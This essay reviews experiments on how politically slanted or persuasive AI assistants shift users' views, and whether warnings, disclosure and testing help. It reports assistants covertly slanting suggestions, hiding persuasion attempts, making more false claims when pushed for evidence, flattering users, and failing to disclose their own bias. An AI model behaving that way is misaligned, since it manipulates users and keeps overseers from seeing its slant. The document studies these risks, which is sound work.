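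In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared the values of models from different regions. They asked models to describe several thousand political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how positively its description portrayed the person. The ratings varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. Chinese models aimed at foreign users also differed from those aimed at domestic users.

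These differences don't show which model is slanted, because there is no agreed neutral rating of a politician to compare the models' ratings with. Buyl and colleagues see this as a problem for any government that wants to require unbiased models. An agency buying models under the American order would also struggle to prove that a model is neutral, but it could check whether the model treats similar requests from opposing sides alike.

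## Experiments on whether a slanted assistant changes users' views

Audits show that some assistants slant their answers, but not whether the slant changes users' views. Researchers have tested this by having people use assistants with known instructions and then measuring the users' opinions. An assistant can argue openly for a position, slant its answers while seeming neutral, or leave out inconvenient facts. Many experiments have tested open argument and several have tested hidden slant, but apparently none has isolated the effect of leaving facts out.

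### Assistants that argue for a position

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statement again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, people ended up 9.4 points closer to that position than a control group that had no such conversation.

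Talking to a model changed people's opinions more than reading its arguments did. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by about 10.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Models told to be as persuasive as possible shifted users' views by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Giving a model details about the user never added more than one point, despite widespread fears of personalised propaganda.

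The extra information was less reliable. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, and nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

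The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce more evidence may run out of good evidence and start making false claims. A government that told an assistant to defend its policies as persuasively as possible might therefore get more false claims without asking for them.

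In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the models more persuasive than every group. The models' advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made a model write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying. These constraints cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

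Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, researchers followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months (median ten). The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fading probably slows over time, because an effect that shrank by 60% every month would be almost zero after ten months.

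Opinions of famous politicians are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the 2,306 American participants talked to a polite, fact-based chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Polskie Radio reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in this experiment were roughly four times those of video advertisements in earlier elections. About a third of the shift remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research.

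Scientific American reported larger shifts in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump, so they may have had less reason to change it.

Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters might be less guarded with an assistant they believed to be neutral.

### Assistants that hide their slant

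Research on assistants with a hidden slant began with software that suggests how to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant with hidden instructions to favour one side, while others wrote without help.

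Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. If everyone with the favourable assistant read its suggestions, it persuaded about 15% of those who would not otherwise have held that view. The critical assistant had a similar-sized effect in the other direction (0.19 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for the favourable one). Because the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, having help with writing can't by itself explain the results.

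Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's, and 30% of those whose views it contradicted, said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. Participants wrote most of their sentences themselves, so they weren't just accepting whatever appeared. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may infer their opinions partly from what they write.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people with felony convictions. In two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and it appeared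 even among people who rejected the suggested text. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, suggestions changed opinions more than showing people ready-made arguments did.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, and asked the assistant for comments before making a final decision.

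Democrats who used the conservative assistant cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. In a separate task on obscure topics, such as a type of marriage that is harder to dissolve, opinions also tended to move towards the assistant's slant.

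Nearly half the participants treated the assistant as an adviser, asking for its opinion on the budget. They may have changed their answers without changing their values, much as a real mayor might follow an official's advice on a subject she knew little about. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so they can't say whether the changes lasted.

The experiment is also the closest anyone seems to have come to testing the effect of omission. The three versions of the assistant used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative one emphasized safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized fairness and support for vulnerable people. Emphasizing some considerations leaves less room for others, but these assistants also recommended different choices, so the effect can't be attributed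 to omission alone.

A proper test would give two groups equally long, entirely true answers, but omit one important fact from one group's version. There is some reason to expect an effect. The Beijing students who read censored news came to trust their government less, so an assistant that withheld the same news might keep trust higher. Its answers would also contain no false claims or weak arguments for users to check or reject.

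### Placement and persuasion compared

One experiment compares ranking with an assistant that steers people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book using either a search page or an assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books for promotion, so people choosing at random would have picked a promoted book 20% of the time.

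| How people chose | Picked a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked promoted books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed promoted books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant that tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

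The detection score is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a conversation made little difference by itself. Most of the effect came from instructing the assistant to persuade, which raised the share of people who picked a promoted book from 26.8% to 61.2%. If 20% would have picked one anyway, the persuading assistant changed the choices of about half of the rest, compared with about 3% for the search page. Hiding the attempt made it less effective, but the assistant still changed the choices of about a quarter of this group.

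The participants may not have cared much which book they got, since fewer than 40% in any group kept their book when offered a dollar instead. People probably hold political values more firmly than a preference between two novels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those values. The search page promoted books only by ranking them higher. On a feed like Douyin's, where users see one clip at a time, placement would matter more.

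### Whether warnings help

The best evidence that warnings help comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed political subjects with a model set up to change their views. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can instruct such models to persuade, and that the models' answers may emphasise one side.

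The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so people seem to have become more careful about political persuasion without rejecting assistants altogether.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than the measured 48%. The model nearly always argued against a person's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, even when nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the measured change may therefore not have been persuasion, and a warning wouldn't have prevented it.

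Other experiments have been less encouraging. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reported that explaining the writing assistant's bias, before or after people used it, did not reduce its influence. In the bookshop experiment, the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could easily have been due to chance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an assistant that flattered its users. People shown detailed labels thought differently of the assistant but were just as likely to be swayed by its advice.

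*Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. These conversations normally reduced belief in the theories by about 11 points. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken this effect. But given the margin of error, the effect could have shrunk by up to about 6 points, so the result doesn't rule out a reduction as large as Orchinik and Rand's.

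Warnings may work best when people can recognise an argument and decide how much weight to give it. They may be less effective when people are influenced by flattery or by wording they have adopted as their own. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It is also unclear whether a warning would keep working after people had seen it many times.

Noticing an assistant's slant may not protect users from its influence. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 54% of participants given a biased assistant recognised the bias, and their opinions seemed to shift as much as those of participants who didn't. This comparison is weak because the groups were small and people who noticed the bias may have differed from the rest. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were sometimes influenced less, although that could also reflect other differences.

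### Repeated use and state positions

There is little evidence on whether people who use an assistant every day gradually absorb its slant or learn to ignore it. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants reported how much their opinion had changed. But everyone talked to an AI, so we can't tell from the data how much their opinions would have changed without one. The participants were also unusually persistent, since 2,644 people had originally registered.

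Users may not learn to distrust a misleading assistant unless they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got feedback on their answers were persuaded less by an assistant with an unhelpful record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. Someone who follows a bad recipe soon finds out, but someone who asks whether an economic policy is working may never learn that the answer was misleading.

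Evidence from Chinese users is equally limited. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China talked about genetically modified food with a chatbot based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Afterward, they viewed the food more favorably and were more willing to eat it. But every group talked to the chatbot, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The participants were also mostly young, urban and college-educated, and the subject was not especially political.

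An earlier Chinese experiment cited in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* found that government chatbots could make people more willing to deal with the authorities online. This does not show that the chatbots made people admire the authorities.

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned Chinese users to an assistant with the state's positions or one without them. The nearest substitute, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), tested whether people outside China resist persuasion by a Chinese model. Participants discussed government surveillance or social media with what they believed was a new American or Chinese model. The model's supposed nationality had no detectable effect on how much it persuaded them.

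This suggests that a foreign label alone doesn't make people more wary. However, the model's arguments were about surveillance in general and didn't defend Beijing's record. People might react differently to a Chinese assistant that praised the Party, especially if they knew the law required it to avoid criticism.

The experiments also measured opinions about policies, candidates or products more often than values. Models persuade largely by supplying facts, and in *Just the Facts* an AI that could use neither facts nor reasoned arguments was much less effective. Facts can help defend a housing policy, but it is less obvious which facts would make someone patriotic, so an assistant might win support for a government's programme more easily than for its official values.

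*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a small experiment on public spending, found that chatbots that appealed to particular values changed people's budget choices more than a neutral chatbot did. But some participants whose values clashed with the chatbot's appeal became more attached to their original choice. If this holds for national values, an assistant that appealed to patriotism could harden opposition among people who don't share the state's idea of patriotism.

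### From feeds to assistants

An assistant can produce an approved answer to almost any question on demand, so it doesn't depend on a supply of official videos as a feed does. The approved message can also fill the whole answer, whereas an official clip competes with the rest of the feed.

Someone who asks an assistant a question is already paying attention, whereas a promoted video has to attract her attention first. She can't skip the slant without also skipping the answer. If she objects, the assistant can reply, which a video can't do. These replies probably explain some of the advantage that conversations had over written messages, but it isn't clear how much, because conversation may also have let the models make more claims.

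Users may also trust an assistant more than a source with an obvious stake in the issue. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, most participants considered the writing assistant knowledgeable about its subject, even when they disagreed with it. Viewers can see when a post comes from a police department's account, but an assistant presents an official view in the same tone as its answers about spelling and cooking.

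These features all suggest that an assistant has a larger effect per contact than ranking does, and the available figures are consistent with this. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 30, the 12.9-point shift from one conversation with a newer model is about 0.43 SD, compared with 0.12 SD from seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed. But the two experiments measured different opinions, and the conversation's effect would be only about 0.06 SD after ten months.

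The total effect also depends on how many people have such conversations. If one user in twenty has a single long political conversation with an assistant in a year, a shift of 12.9 points raises the average across all users by about 0.6 points, and a remaining shift of 1.9 points raises it by about 0.1. A feed with a weaker effect per clip could shift the average more if it reaches everyone every day.

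Participants in most experiments were also paid to pay attention. In the 2025 British experiments, people could have left after two turns but stayed for an average of seven, which suggests they were interested. Still, they had agreed to take a survey, and the researchers chose the subject. Many users of a real assistant rarely ask about politics, and those who do may want a two-line answer. Hackenburg and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that differences in how many people a message reaches often matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

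Real users can check an answer against a newspaper, a friend or another assistant, which should weaken the effect of a slant unless those sources share it. A user who knows that the government requires favourable answers should learn little from getting one, as in the model of the citizen whose feed is always positive. But the experiments on warnings suggest that people only partly discount answers they know are slanted.

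A public feed also has an advantage over an assistant because it can show users that everyone else has seen the same message, as a trending list full of official slogans does. A conversation with an assistant is private, so if the assistant claimed that most people agree with the government, users would have to trust that claim.

A slanted assistant can probably shift the views of someone who consults it about an unfamiliar policy more than a promoted clip can. It is much less certain whether it would change more minds across a population. That would depend on how often people asked political questions and whether small effects accumulated over months, which nobody has measured properly.

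### The argument over state-set values

Supporters of state-set values can point out that no assistant is free of values. In Fisher and colleagues' study, even the neutral assistant moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction when they discussed topics that liberals usually support. If some slant is unavoidable, an elected government arguably has a better claim to choose it than a private company. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive models could gain power simply by deciding which positions the models argue for.

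Steering can also do good. The conversations in *Just the Facts* reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and models in the 2026 British experiments raised far more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. A government might reasonably want assistants to correct dangerous medical myths. It could do this openly, since an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade worked about as well as one that was told to.

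The main objection is that a government has an interest in many of the answers. Citizens may use an assistant to decide whether the police are behaving well or whether to vote for the opposition. A government that controls those answers can protect itself from the judgement that is supposed to restrain it. The argument from elections also gives little support to a government, such as China's, that voters can't remove.

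A national rule can also spread mistakes. Users of one company's model may notice its errors by trying a rival, but not if the law imposes the same errors on every company. They are unlikely to notice them otherwise, because people in the 2026 experiments were barely more likely to suspect a model of making things up when more of its claims were false.

The case for state-set values is therefore strongest when the aim is to correct factual errors, outsiders can check the facts, and users know about the policy. A government that wants favourable answers about itself has the weakest case, particularly if it hides the instruction.

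### Disclosure, testing and choice

Publishing an assistant's instructions would help journalists and researchers spot any that slant its political answers, even if few users read them. It would also give users the information they need to discount a slanted answer. The experiments suggest that a short, plain warning alongside political answers would sometimes help more than a long document on a company's website, but they don't suggest that either would eliminate the slant's effect on users' views.

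A company could also publish its entire system prompt without revealing preferences the model learned in training. For example, when the China Media Project questioned Alibaba's Qwen3 about its approach to China, the model produced rules such as focusing on the country's achievements and avoiding criticism, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. For questions about Kenya or Belgium, it described rules requiring neutral answers. A model's description of its own rules may be inaccurate.

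Testers also cannot rely on a model to disclose its slant. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined whether models disclose the influence of their own values. In a task about a tweet on highly capable AI, models that gave biased answers rarely mentioned any possible bias in their answers or written reasoning.

Testers outside the company therefore have to compare answers. They can ask the same question about several governments, ask it in different languages, and check each answer against a list of facts that a fair one should include. Checking against the list is especially important because users have trouble noticing omissions. Testers also need to repeat these tests after updates, since one changed instruction can alter every answer.

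These tests measure only what an assistant writes. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to measure an assistant's effect on users. It compares how people's opinions change after conversations with ordinary assistants and after deliberative polls, in which a group of citizens discuss an issue with the help of balanced information. If an assistant consistently moved people in the opposite direction from a well-run poll, that would be a reason to look for a slant, but not proof of one, because poll organisers also have to decide what counts as balanced.

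Being able to switch providers helps only if the alternatives differ. Chinese users can switch from DeepSeek to Ernie Bot, but both have to follow the same rules. Users elsewhere have more options, though fewer than there are brands, and someone who avoids Chinese assistants could still use a Chinese model under another name. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that models built on Alibaba's Qwen family made up 39% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in the first half of 2025.

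Choosing an American model doesn't fully solve the problem either. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Governments could make the choice of model more useful by requiring products to name the model they run on and to let people move their saved conversations to another provider. Where assistants from different countries are available, people can already check an answer to an important political question easily by asking two of them, in two languages if possible.
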